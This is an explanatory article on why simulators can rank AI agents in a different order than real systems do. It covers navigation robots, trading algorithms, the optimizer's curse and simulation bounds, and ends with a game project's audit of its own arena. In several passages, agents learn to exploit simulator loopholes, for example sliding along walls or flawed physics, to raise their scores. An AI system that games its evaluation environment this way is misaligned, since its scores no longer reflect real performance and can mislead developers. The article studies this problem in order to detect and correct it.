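# Ranking reversals between simulators and real systems

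## What does it mean for a simulator to rank agents wrongly?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a neural network that steers a wheeled robot using its camera. The mapping from observations to actions is called a policy, and researchers often use "agent" and "policy" interchangeably.

A simulator is an artificial environment in which developers train or compare agents. It includes everything that affects a score: the rules, the physics, the opponents and the scoring formula. The real system is where the agent will work after deployment, such as a live game with its players, a physical robot in a building, or a financial market.

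Developers compare agents in simulators because real trials are slow and expensive. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested nine navigation agents on a small wheeled robot and in a simulated copy of the same room. The robot trials took 40.5 hours and needed a person to watch them, while the simulated trials took under a minute. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) adds that the burden of real trials grows as robots become more general, because they need testing in more situations.

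A simulator ranks two agents wrongly when the one that scores higher in the simulator performs worse in the real system. This is a case of ranking reversal, in which the order of two agents flips between two sets of conditions. Developers often score several agents in a simulator and deploy the one that comes first, which works only if the order carries over to the real system.

### Inflated scores and wrong orders

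Agents usually do worse outside the simulator than in it. AWS's *Simulated-to-real performance gaps*, a documentation page for a small self-driving race car, gives the standard explanation that a simulation cannot capture every aspect of the real world accurately, so models trained in it may not work well in the real world. But the phrase "performance gap" covers two different failures.

Suppose every agent scores 20 points higher in the simulator than in reality. Anyone who reads the scores as forecasts will expect too much, and may deploy an agent that is not good enough for the job. But the best agent still ranks first, so the inflation doesn't affect which agent to choose. It affects that choice only when it differs between agents by enough to change their order.

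Researchers who study human drivers in simulators have long made a similar distinction. *Beyond Basics* defines absolute validity as no statistical difference between measurements in the simulator and on the road, and relative validity as a factor having the same influence in both. In its example, the numbers for drunk and sober drivers may differ between simulator and road, but the simulator has relative validity if alcohol changes driving in a similar way in both. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* calls relative validity sufficient for many applications and notes that absolute validity may be hard to obtain. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to robot arms. For a developer who must choose between two policies to deploy, they treat the relevant outcome as whether the simulation preserves the policies' real order.

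### A table with two agents

The following scores are invented. The loose simulator contains a loophole, a feature that an agent can exploit but that the real system lacks. The developers have closed this loophole in the constrained simulator.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose simulator | 90 | 75 | A, by 15 |
| Constrained simulator | 62 | 71 | B, by 9 |
| Real system | 60 | 70 | B, by 10 |

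Agent A scores 30 points lower on the real system than in the loose simulator, and agent B scores 5 points lower. Each drop is the agent's simulator-specific gain, the part of its score that it would not obtain in reality. A's whole lead came from the loophole, and A trails by 9 points when the loophole is closed.

The table contains two reversals. One is between the loose and constrained simulators, and developers can find it by running the agents in both. The other, between the loose simulator and the real system, shows up only in real trials. This second reversal is the harmful one, because a developer who trusted the loose simulator would deploy A and lose 10 points of real performance.

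A developer who had only the first two rows would know that at least one simulator ranks the pair wrongly, because the two disagree, but not which one. The constrained simulator is right in this example because the third row was written to agree with it. Closing a loophole could also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one, for instance if the change introduced a new error.

Kadian and colleagues' measurements show both outcomes. In their simulator, Habitat, an agent that hit an obstacle slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Some agents learned to exploit the sliding as a shortcut. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when an agent reaches its goal by a short path. Two of the agents estimate distances from an ordinary camera image, and one has a depth sensor.

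| Agent | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated depth, training with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth, training without sliding | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Depth sensor, training with sliding | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The two estimated-depth agents repeat the pattern of A and B. The agent trained with sliding leads by 0.05 in the simulator with sliding on, but trails by 0.14 with sliding off and by 0.08 on the robot. The agents in the lower two rows instead rank in the same order on the robot as in the simulator with sliding on, and in the reverse order with sliding off. Each agent made only 45 runs on the robot, so the 0.08 gap there is modest evidence, and the 0.02 gap between the lower two agents may be chance.

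### Three meanings of "fairer"

People who tighten a simulator often describe the result as fairer, and they may mean any of three things.

A contest between agents is fair only if none of them gains an advantage from its seat, its side of the board or its connection. The remedy is often simple. In Softmax's *magent battle*, a game in which two AI commanders each lead 81 identical soldiers, the starting positions are slightly asymmetric, so the commanders play every match twice, swapping sides in between. OverGrid's *When the arena lies, do not add more games*, a research note from a strategy-game project, describes a control experiment with the same program in every seat. One seat won 67.4% of the two-player games that ran to completion. If different programs had played in those seats, the results of an unbalanced schedule would have reflected seating as well as skill. The developers found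 defects in their test set-up and stopped using the older data to rank programs.

Fairness between machine and human is a separate demand, and a harder one to define. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, start from the common view that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They then list seven respects in which a program and a person can differ:

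- input: the program may read exact positions from a data structure while the person sees a screen;
- output: the program may act faster or more precisely than a hand on a mouse;
- experience: the two may have spent very different amounts of time on the game;
- knowledge: one side may have opening books or tables that the other lacks;
- compute: one side may have far more processing power;
- psychology: people tire and become nervous;
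- common sense: people already know that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth having.

DeepMind addressed one difference in input by changing AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. An earlier version could observe the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from a player. The later version had to move a camera across the map, much as a person does. But Canaan and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all seven differences, because an opponent equal to a human in every respect would effectively have to be a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. Which differences matter also depends partly on convention. For example, people praise a chess player for memorising more openings than her rival, but may complain when a machine has the same advantage.

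A realism constraint makes the simulator behave more like the real system, regardless of which contestants are being compared. The simulated car in AWS's race takes about ten actions a second because the computer on the physical car makes about ten decisions a second. Switching off sliding in Habitat is another realism constraint.

One rule can serve several of these purposes. Requiring AlphaStar to use a camera view made its matches against people fairer and made the test more realistic for anyone who wanted an agent to play the live game through the ordinary interface.

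### When the real system is unfair

A simulator cannot be both fair and realistic when the real system favours some agents for reasons other than the skill under test. Making the comparison fair means removing an advantage that exists in the real system.

Automated trading shows how a simulator can rank agents wrongly. For about two decades, researchers compared trading algorithms in simulated markets and came to accept this ranking: AA beat GDX, GDX beat ZIP, and ZIP beat ZIC, which quotes random prices within a limit. Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, examined how such simulators treat time. Their older simulator, BSE, selects one trader at random, waits for its order, lets all the others update, and advances the clock by a fixed step. A trader that computes for ten seconds uses as much simulated time as one that computes for a millisecond, and nothing in the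 market changes while it computes. This is a fair test of how well algorithms choose prices, but in a real market a faster rival may complete a trade while a slow algorithm is still calculating, so the slow algorithm's order arrives after the market has changed.

Rollins and Cliff therefore built a second version in which the traders run in parallel. Each trader gets about the same share of processor time, and the exchange handles orders as they arrive, so a fast algorithm can start on its next order before a slow one has finished its first. They ran four pairings, each for about 9,500 market sessions per version. AA beat ZIC in both versions, but the other three results reversed. GDX beat ZIP by 6,538 sessions to 2,962 in the old simulator and lost by 2,574 to 6,926 in the new one. ZIP also overtook AA, and GDX, an elaborate algorithm from IBM, fell behind ZIC, which trades randomly and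 has a core of one line of code. In *Methods Matter*, a follow-up with more pairings, Cliff and Rollins (2020) found that a rule built to trade at zero profit consistently outperformed two of the adaptive algorithms under the more realistic conditions.

These experiments show a reversal between two simulators, not between a simulator and a real market. The parallel simulator is arguably more like a real exchange, but only in how it handles time. The reversal also depended on the mix of traders, since AA still beat ZIP in the parallel simulator when AA traders were a small minority.

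Canaan and colleagues point out that a very high rate of action, or access to more information than a person could process, may be unfair in a game but extremely desirable in a practical application. If the deployed agent will be able to react in a few milliseconds, a simulator that imposes human reaction times is fairer to people but less realistic. Whether a constraint makes a ranking more useful therefore depends on where the agent will be used.

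### Constraints in testing and constraints in training

Developers can apply a constraint when they test agents, when they train them, or both. The difference matters for what a reversal means.

When a constraint is added only at test time, the same agents are scored again without retraining. In the invented table, agent A scores 90 in the loose simulator and 62 in the constrained one. It learned its habits while the loophole was open and is now tested with it closed. Kadian and colleagues also held their nine agents fixed and changed only the test conditions when they searched for better simulator settings.

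Adding the constraint during training changes the agents. An agent that never had the loophole may learn a sound route instead of a shortcut, or it may learn less because the task is harder. The score of 62 does not predict how well this new agent, A2, would do. A reversal at test time is therefore evidence about the finished agents. It does not show that A's training method is worse than B's, since A's method might produce the better agent once the loophole is removed from training.

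It is hard to predict from the Habitat experiment whether more realistic training will improve an agent's performance on a real robot. Among agents with a depth sensor, the one trained with sliding scored 0.64 on the robot, and the two trained without it scored 0.59 and 0.74. Among agents with only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61, and the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44, so the more realistic training, without sliding, went with worse real performance. It is hard to say why, because all the agents trained without sliding also trained with simulated movement errors, and those trained with sliding did not.

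### Two claims

The claim that fairness or realism constraints can change how agents rank needs a separate test from the claim that a simulator's ranking is therefore weak evidence of an agent's quality in use.

A few sound examples are enough to show that reordering can happen, and the trading algorithms and the Habitat agents largely show this. The claim about weak evidence needs more support, because it depends on how often reversals occur and how much harm they do. Reversals might be rare, or they might mainly affect agents that perform almost equally well in reality, where a wrong choice does little harm. Among the 36 pairs formed by the nine Habitat agents, Kadian and colleagues counted nine reversals between the simulator with sliding and the robot. The agent that scored highest in that simulator was still the best on the robot, so a developer who deployed it would have chosen correctly,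 but it led the simulated ranking by only 0.01.

Recent results from robotics are mixed. Nishizawa and colleagues built simulations of three workplaces from camera recordings and compared two policies on three tasks in each. The simulations ranked the two policies in the same order as the real tests in eight of the nine comparisons. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies with sequential tests, reports that existing simulators and video-generating models predict real performance only weakly when the evaluation covers a large and diverse set of starting conditions.

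## Why does a new constraint help some agents more than others?

A simulator score is the sum of an agent's real performance, its simulator-specific gain and noise:

S = R + G + N

R is the agent's average result over many trials in the real system. G is its average result over many simulated runs minus R, so it is negative when the agent does worse in the simulator than in reality. N is the part of the score due to luck in the particular runs, and it averages to zero over many repeats.

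Adding a constraint at test time doesn't change R, because the agent and the real system stay the same, but it does change G. In the invented table, closing the loophole cut agent A's gain from 30 points to 2 and agent B's from 5 to 1. The constraint helped B only relative to A, since B lost 4 points and A lost 28.

### When the order reverses

Subtracting one agent's score from another's gives

S(A) − S(B) = [R(A) − R(B)] + [G(A) − G(B)] + [N(A) − N(B)]

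A gain that both agents share cancels out in the second bracket. Ignoring noise, the simulator reverses the agents' ranking when the difference in gains has the opposite sign to the real difference and is larger in magnitude. The real difference here was −10. In the loose simulator, the difference in gains was +25, which put A ahead by 15. In the constrained simulator, it was only +1, so B stayed ahead.

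The condition explains why closely matched agents swap ranks so easily. Two agents one point apart in reality will swap if the weaker one gains two points more than the stronger, whereas agents 30 points apart will swap only if the loophole is very large.

It also lets a developer learn something from two simulators without real trials. A's lead went from +15 to −9, so the difference in gains must have changed by 24 points. That alone doesn't show which simulator is faulty.

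### How large a lead is safe?

Suppose every agent's simulator score S is within e points of its real performance. If agent A leads agent B by more than 2e in the simulator, A also outperforms B in the real system. A's real performance is at least S(A) − e, which is greater than S(B) + e, the most B's can be.

In the constrained simulator, the errors are 2 points and 1 point, so e is 2 and any lead above 4 points is safe, including B's lead of 9. In the loose simulator, A's error is 30 points, so only a lead above 60 would be safe, and A's lead of 15 is too small to show which agent is better on the real system.

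A smaller lead may still reflect the real order, but this isn't guaranteed. Even so, the agent that ranks first in the simulator can be at most 2e worse in reality than the best agent in the comparison, because only larger errors could hide a larger gap.

The rule is stricter than necessary when errors are large but similar. If every agent gains between 18 and 22 points, e is 22, but a lead of more than 4 points still can't be reversed, because only differences between the errors can change the order.

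### How small errors grow with the horizon

Developers rarely know e, since measuring it takes the real trials they were hoping to avoid. Theory can supply an upper limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. After each action the simulator also draws the next state of the world from a set of probabilities, which differ somewhat from the real ones. A "simulation lemma" converts these one-step errors into a limit on the error in the agent's total reward. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give it in this form, which holds for every policy:

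|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

V is the policy's expected total reward, and R_max is the largest reward available in one step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ at 0.99, that horizon is 100 steps. The last term, d, is the worst one-step error anywhere in the simulator, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system assign to any set of next states, and it ranges from 0 to 1. This version of the bound assumes the simulator's reward rule is exactly right. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states a similar bound for simulators whose rewards are also slightly off.

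The horizon is squared because the simulator can err at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each error can put the agent in a state where the value of the rest of the run is off by up to R_max/(1 − γ).

With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a γ of 0.99, a perfect agent scores 100. If the simulator's worst one-step error is 0.001, the lemma gives an e of 10, and only leads above 20 points are certain to be correct. If the worst error is 0.01, e is 100, which is the whole range of possible scores, so the bound is useless. With a γ of 0.9, the maximum score is 10, and a one-step error of 0.001 gives an e of 0.1. That is 1% of the range, compared with 10% when γ is 0.99.

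These figures are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller. Only errors in the states an agent visits affect its score. Dann and colleagues show that the gap for a given policy is limited by the one-step errors, weighted by how often they occur under that policy. This is the main reason agents in the same simulator have different gains.

One example is a flat space divided by a wall with a small gap in it. An agent starts on the left and has to reach the right, but a strong wind in the gap and in front of it pushes the agent downward. The simulator was trained on random movements, which included too little data from around the gap, so it predicted the wind there badly. Correcting the wind would change the score of an agent that heads for the gap much more than that of an agent that wanders on the left, because the first encounters the error on every trip and the second rarely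 does.

### Why training finds loopholes

Training tends to enlarge the differences in gain, which might be harmless if they were small and random. A learning algorithm changes the agent in whatever way raises its simulator score, which includes both R and G. A change that raises gain by 3 points and lowers real performance by 1 point raises the score by 2, so the algorithm keeps it.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a learner will use flawed physics whenever this improves its simulated performance, and that the behaviour it learns may damage a real robot. The simulated robots that slid along walls had exploited flawed physics in a milder way. High average accuracy gives little protection because, as Dann and colleagues point out, a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on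 a single crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly.

An agent that trained elsewhere, or with a weaker algorithm, may never have found the loophole, in which case closing it doesn't lower the agent's score. So the agents that fall furthest under a new constraint may well be the ones that were optimized most heavily for the old simulator.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* that benchmark simulators are supposed to stand in for learning in deployment, but that pursuing high scores can lead researchers to focus exclusively on solving the simulator. A researcher who tries many designs and keeps those that score well is also selecting for R plus G.

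### Why the top scorer disappoints

The top-scoring agent's score tends to overstate its real performance, even when no agent exploits the simulator. Suppose a developer compares ten agents, each with a real performance of 60, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent with the luckiest error ranks first. Its score will average about 67.7, which is 7.7 points above its real performance.

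James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The figures below come from their paper, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last column is calculated for a standard deviation of 5.

| Equally good agents compared | Winner's average excess, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
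| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |

The winner's error, meaning its score minus its real performance, cannot average below zero. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best agent and its real performance is no higher, so its error is at least as large as the best agent's. The best agent's error averages zero because nobody chose that agent for its score.

When all ten agents are equally good, the curse makes the forecast too high but does not make the choice worse. Choices get worse when the agents differ by amounts similar to the noise. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. When the true values are 55, 60 and 65, the best agent comes first 73% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by an average of 2.7 points. When they are 50,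 60 and 70, the best agent comes first 92% of the time, and the excess falls to about 1 point. The original paper put the excess in the 55-60-65 case at only 1.1 points because of an error in its simulation model, so the excess shrinks more slowly than first reported as the gaps between agents grow.

Because of the curse, a new constraint can appear to hurt the winning agent even when it has no effect. Suppose the developer of the ten equal agents adds a rule that affects none of them and runs them all again. The old winner will probably lose its place, since it has only a one in ten chance of being luckiest again, and its score will fall by 7.7 points on average. The developer could see the same changes if the rule had closed a loophole. To tell the two apart, the developer has to rerun the old simulator with fresh random starts as well, and compare the constrained scores with those.

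Four times as many runs would halve the standard deviation of the noise and reduce the winner's excess to about 3.9 points. But extra runs don't reduce simulator-specific gains. If those gains vary by 5 points from one agent to the next, the winner will tend to be an agent with a large gain, however many runs the developer does.

Errors that agents share do less harm than independent ones. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, each equally likely to look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the chooser picks it. If both errors always go the same way, the chance is 50%, and on average the chosen option looks no better than it is. Developers can give every agent the same starting positions, so that an easy start helps them all. Some bias usually remains, because agents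 respond differently to the same start. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies models that share a single validation set and notes that the winner's apparent performance is still biased upward.

Training makes the same kind of selection among an enormous number of possible policies. Muratore and colleagues call the result simulation optimization bias. They consider domain randomization, in which an agent trains across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, for example with different masses or amounts of friction. For an agent tuned on n sampled versions, the bias is

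E[best average score on the n versions] − best average score over all versions

where E means the average over possible samples. The first term gets the advantage of tuning after the draw. The bias is therefore never negative, even if the errors in the sampled versions are themselves unbiased.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the setting with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible and can only choose how far to extend the spring. The springs on the two planets have different starting extensions. If the training sample contains only Mars, the best choice leaves the Martian spring with no energy, and the predicted height is zero. On Venus, the same choice throws the person into the air. If both planets are equally likely, two samples miss one of them half the time, and ten samples miss one about once in 500 times. Muratore and colleagues prove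 that, on average, the inflated estimate never rises as the number of sampled versions grows.

### A constraint that changes the best strategy

So far, the constraint has only removed something false from an agent's score, but it can also change which strategy is best. *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies* (Dumnich and Wolfe, 2025) shows this with a shooting game small enough to work out by hand.

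A shooter and a target occupy a row of three places: left, centre and right. The target starts with a health of 1, and the shooter earns a reward of 1 for reducing it to zero. A kill that comes one turn later is worth 0.9 times as much. On each turn the target stays put, moves left or moves right, with equal probability. The shooter can move towards the target or fire one of two weapons:

- The Golden Gun kills the target if both are in the same place and otherwise does nothing.
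- The Klobb removes 0.75 of health in the same place, 0.50 from one place away and 0.25 from two places away.

Suppose the shooter stands in the centre and sees an unhurt target there too. If information arrives instantly, the target really is there. The Golden Gun is then the better choice because it kills the target at once, for a reward of 1. The Klobb leaves the target with 0.25 health, and a second shot finishes it from any distance, for a reward of 0.9.

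If the information arrives one turn late, the shooter sees where the target was before its latest move, so there is only a one in three chance that the target is still in the centre. The target is never more than one place from the centre, so each Klobb shot removes at least half of its health. Two shots are certain to kill it, and the Klobb is still worth 0.9. The Golden Gun kills at once a third of the time, for a reward of 1. Otherwise it misses, and the shooter can fall back on two Klobb shots, which kill on the third turn for a reward of 0.81. The Golden Gun's average reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.81, or about 0.87.

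| First shot from the centre | No delay | Delay of one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gun | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Klobb | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the real game has the delay and the simulator doesn't, the agent that opens with the Golden Gun scores 0.13 higher in the simulator than in the real game, while the Klobb agent scores the same in both. The Klobb agent leads by only 0.03 in the real game, so the order reverses in the simulator. Firing a precise weapon at a target in plain view is good play when the view is up to date, so the reversal doesn't involve a bug or a cheat.

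The size of the constraint also matters. The Golden Gun loses value steadily as more messages arrive late. By the arithmetic above, the break-even point is a 79% chance of delay, close to the 80% that Dumnich and Wolfe report. A simulator that delayed half of the messages would be more realistic than one with no delay, but it would still rank the two openings wrongly for a game in which every message is late.

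Dumnich and Wolfe also trained agents in a three-player shooting simulation, against two opponents that followed hand-written rules. The learning agent had a special attack with a longer range that needed more precise aim. They trained one policy at each of six average delays, from zero to 1,600 milliseconds, and tested each policy at every delay. The policy trained without delay relied heavily on the special attack. It performed best when there was no delay, but the policy trained at 200 milliseconds performed best at average delays from 100 to 800. The penalty for ignoring delay in training averaged 631 points of reward when the special attack had to be aimed almost perfectly, but only 97 when a shot could be off by up to three of an agent's steps and still hit.

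The policy trained with a 200-millisecond delay had learned a different way of playing, which retesting the original policy would not have revealed. It also did well at delays fairly far from 200 milliseconds, so a training constraint may be useful without matching reality exactly. But all the tests used a simulated game, and the ranking could be different with real networks and human opponents.

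### When a constraint goes too far

In the shooting game, the table shows that adding an unnecessary delay to the simulator does more than three times as much harm as leaving out a real one. Suppose a developer adds a one-turn delay to make the simulator more realistic, but the deployed agent will receive its information instantly. The Klobb agent ranks first in the simulator, by 0.90 to 0.87, so the developer deploys it. In the real game, the Golden Gun agent would have scored 1.00, which is 0.10 more than the Klobb agent. If the real game does have the delay and the simulator leaves it out, the developer's choice scores only 0.03 below the best agent.

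In terms of the decomposition, a constraint that bans something the real system allows gives a negative gain to any agent that makes good use of what is banned. Suppose agent C scores 80 in reality and agent D scores 70, and 25 of C's points come from reacting within a few milliseconds, which the deployed hardware allows. Imposing human reaction times in a simulator that ranked the two correctly would lower C's score to 55 and leave D's at 70, so the simulator would wrongly rank D first.

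Agents A and C both lose the lead when the simulator's rules tighten, so the drop alone doesn't show that the leader had been cheating. The two cases differ in whether the leader's behaviour still works on the real system. A developer can often check that directly, for example by measuring the delay on the deployed connection or finding out how quickly the hardware responds, and this may take much less effort than a full set of real trials.

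Retraining under the speed limit might produce a slower version of C that does well without relying on speed. But that agent would be built for a limit that doesn't exist. In a similar case, when Dumnich and Wolfe removed the delay, the policies trained with it lost to the one trained without it.

### Fitting a simulator to policy performance

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that the simulator that best predicts what happens next is in general not the one that produces the best real policies. They call this an objective mismatch, and think developers have the wrong target when they try to make a simulator more realistic by improving its predictions, as they usually do. Dann and colleagues give an extreme example, a room in which a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static predicts the room badly,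 but it gives every policy exactly the right score if the static doesn't affect the task.

Both papers therefore propose to fit the simulator to the performance of policies, but in different ways. Anand and colleagues start from a condition on actions:

argmax Q(simulated) = argmax Q(real), in every state

Q is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Argmax selects the action with the highest Q. The simulator can be wrong about every Q value as long as the best action is the same as in the real system. An agent that learns to act optimally in such a simulator will also act optimally in the real system.

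Their method alternates between two levels. The inner level trains a policy in the simulator. The outer level runs that policy in the real system, calculates how the policy would change if the simulator's settings changed, and adjusts the settings in the direction that raises real performance. In a test with a small simulated quadcopter, the simulator began with half the correct mass, and the policy it produced hovered in the wrong place. After the adjustments, the policy performed almost perfectly, although the fitted mass still differed from the true one.

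That last result is a reason for caution when ranking agents. A wrong mass that suits one policy may not suit another that flies differently, and the condition on best actions does not limit the scores of suboptimal policies. The method also finds only local optima, needs heavy computation, and assumes that the simulator and the real system represent states in the same way.

Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest gap between real and simulated performance across all policies of interest. This is better suited to ranking because the largest gap is the e in the 2e guarantee. A simulator that does well on this objective therefore also preserves the order of any two agents whose scores differ by at least a moderate amount.

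Nobody can test every policy, so the researchers train an adversarial policy to find the simulator's mistakes, using the same tendency to exploit loopholes that policies show in ordinary training. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the policy earns reward for reaching states where the critic detects large errors. The researchers then collect real data in those states and train the simulator on it.

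On five control tasks, this approach cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where small mistakes matter most, such as contact with the ground. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. New policies trained entirely inside the learned simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks tested, while policies from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three. The conventional method differed in how it collected data and in how it fitted the simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

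In both papers, the "real" system was a simulation. For the quadcopter, it was a second copy of the same simulator with a different mass, and Dann and colleagues used standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Both papers measured how well newly trained policies performed, not whether the fitted simulator ranked existing agents correctly.

Real data can't remove all of a simulator's error either. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (2026) extends the simulation lemma by splitting that error into two parts. The first comes from differences between the conditions in which developers calibrated the simulator and those in which the agent will work, and randomised real experiments can identify it. The second is left over from the form of the model itself, and further interaction can't reduce it.

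## What did one game project find when it audited its own arena?

OverGrid's developers dropped their older rankings in July 2026 after auditing their arena, the program that plays agents against each other and records the results. The evidence comes from *AI Field Notes*, a collection of the project's own articles, not from reviewed research.

### The game and its agents

OverGrid is a board game for two to six players. On each turn, a player gets three pieces, each made of five cubes, and must place all three so that they connect to the player's territory. Claiming an ordinary square earns 5 points, and capturing one by surrounding it earns 10. Some squares have a printed height, and a player who builds to exactly that height and captures the square earns a bonus of 10 to 30 points. When no ordinary squares are neutral, the players finish the round, and the highest score wins.

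A single turn offers far more choices than a program can examine quickly. In one opening on a 9 × 9 board, OverGrid counted 330,437 legal ways to place the three pieces. The program therefore lists candidate moves up to a fixed limit, and the agent picks from that list. The limit is now 800 moves in a two-player game and 250 in one with more players.

The project gave four of its agents names and playing styles. Alai keeps its options open, Petra goes for height squares, Ender blocks its opponents' plans, and Bean takes risks. OverGrid's *The persona placebo* reports their rankings over 1,584 games with two, four or six players. The schedule balanced the agents across seats and first moves. Ender led the two-player games with a figure of 0.700, presumably a share of the wins or match points, and Petra led the larger games.

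### One policy in every seat

The developers then ran a control experiment in which one policy, Balanced, played every seat. Balanced is deterministic and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Since the contestants were identical, a large and consistent difference in wins had to come from the seats or the arena.

They scheduled 360 games on 30 maps, 72 for each number of players. The games used 12 random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance events in a game. Each agent could consider 400 moves per turn, and a game stopped after 120 turns if nobody had won. OverGrid reports these shares of the games that ran to completion:

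| Players | Equal share | Strongest seat | Weakest seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 47.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 52.2% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 47.6% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 40.6% | 1.0% |

A 1.0% share of 72 games is less than one win, so the tally presumably split tied games between players. The six-player percentages are consistent with 48 completed games, with 19.5 wins for the strongest seat and 0.5 for the weakest.

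Seat 1 won more than half of the completed games with only one of the 12 seeds, so a few unusual games don't explain the two-player result.

The control shows that something about the seats mattered, but not what. OverGrid points out that each seat combined a home position on the board, a colour and a fixed place in the turn order. Moving last might be a real advantage in this game. With six players, seat 1 took neutral squares fastest, at 1.79 per decision, and won 1.0% of completed games. Seat 6 took them slowest, at 1.31, but collected the most height points and won 40.6%. Acting later may have let it exploit positions that the others had left exposed, or it may have had a better list of moves to choose from.

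### Two faults in the arena

The developers looked for a cause in the program and found two faults. The first was that the order of the candidate move list depended on absolute board coordinates, so players on opposite sides of a mirrored board could get different lists in equivalent positions. For example, the same strong capture might be number 300 on one player's list and number 500 on the other's. If the program kept only the first 400 moves, the second player would never consider that capture.

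An earlier version of the program had a related problem. According to OverGrid, the program's first 400 moves could concentrate on one orientation of a single piece and leave out obvious moves that needed another orientation. The program left out the same moves every time, so repeating a game exactly would not have exposed the problem.

Balanced seating doesn't fully protect a ranking against this fault. It cancels an advantage that is equal for every agent, but the effect of a missing move depends on how an agent plays. Suppose Petra and Ender are equally good when both have a fair list. The north home's list includes most of the moves that reach height squares, while the south home's list omits most of them. Petra relies on those moves more than Ender does, so it wins 55% of its games from the north and 35% from the south. It averages 45%, so Ender ranks first even though the two are equally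 skilled and played each home equally often.

The second fault was in how some games ended. Late in a game, players may keep recapturing the same squares from each other, which the developers call a flip war. The arena had a rule for detecting flip wars and judging the winner, but it ignored certain black squares after players had cleared them, and it could end a game before everyone had taken the same number of turns.

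OverGrid's *Fast expansion is not control* shows why those missing turns matter. In its example of a four-player game, Blue takes the last neutral square and leads by 10 points, but the other three players each have a turn left in the round. After those turns, Blue is 15 points behind. An arena that scored the game right after Blue's move would record the wrong winner. Such mistakes would favour an agent that expands early over one that scores heavily in its last turn, even if the second wins more often when games are played to the end.

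The ending rule can't directly explain the seat table, because the table leaves out the six control games that the arena judged early. The candidate lists and real advantages of position or turn order could each explain part of it.

### Testing the repair

The developers changed the program to list moves relative to a player's home and to let every round finish before judging a flip war. They then had to check the new version without knowing the correct move in most positions.

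They used metamorphic tests, which check whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. If the board turns through 180 degrees and the players swap homes, the position is equivalent to the old one. The agent should therefore choose the same move, rotated with the board. The arena had to meet five requirements:

- Swapping the players' labels must not change the result.
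- After a rotation and a swap of homes, the candidate list, move, score, winner and ending must all correspond.
- Changing the number of parallel processes, or the order in which they run the games, must not change the record of any game.
- Replaying every recorded command through the rules must reproduce the position and the score.
- Every player must receive all the turns owed in a round.

These tests require exact agreement, so one mismatch reveals a fault. The seat control could give only statistical evidence, because even a fair arena produces somewhat uneven results over 72 games.

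The repaired arena passed all 32 tests. The developers replayed 32 games, covering 1,496 turns and 13,464 commands, and found no differences in moves, scores, winners, endings or the amount of computation. This is good evidence that the repair removed the two known faults, at least in the games tested.

Symmetry tests can't detect a fault that affects both players equally. If the program omits an important move from both players' lists, the lists still match after a rotation. The same round of testing revealed such a fault. With the list limited to 100 moves, two games ran past 500 turns with 78.4% and 87.5% of the territory complete, because the list could omit moves that would have claimed more neutral squares. Raising the limit to 800 revealed between 12 and 33 such moves. The unchanged scoring formula ranked the best of them first, so the agent could have chosen a good move if the list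 had included one.

The tests also don't show that the game is balanced, because the player who moves last could have an advantage even if the program handles every position correctly.

### Why the developers withdrew the ranking

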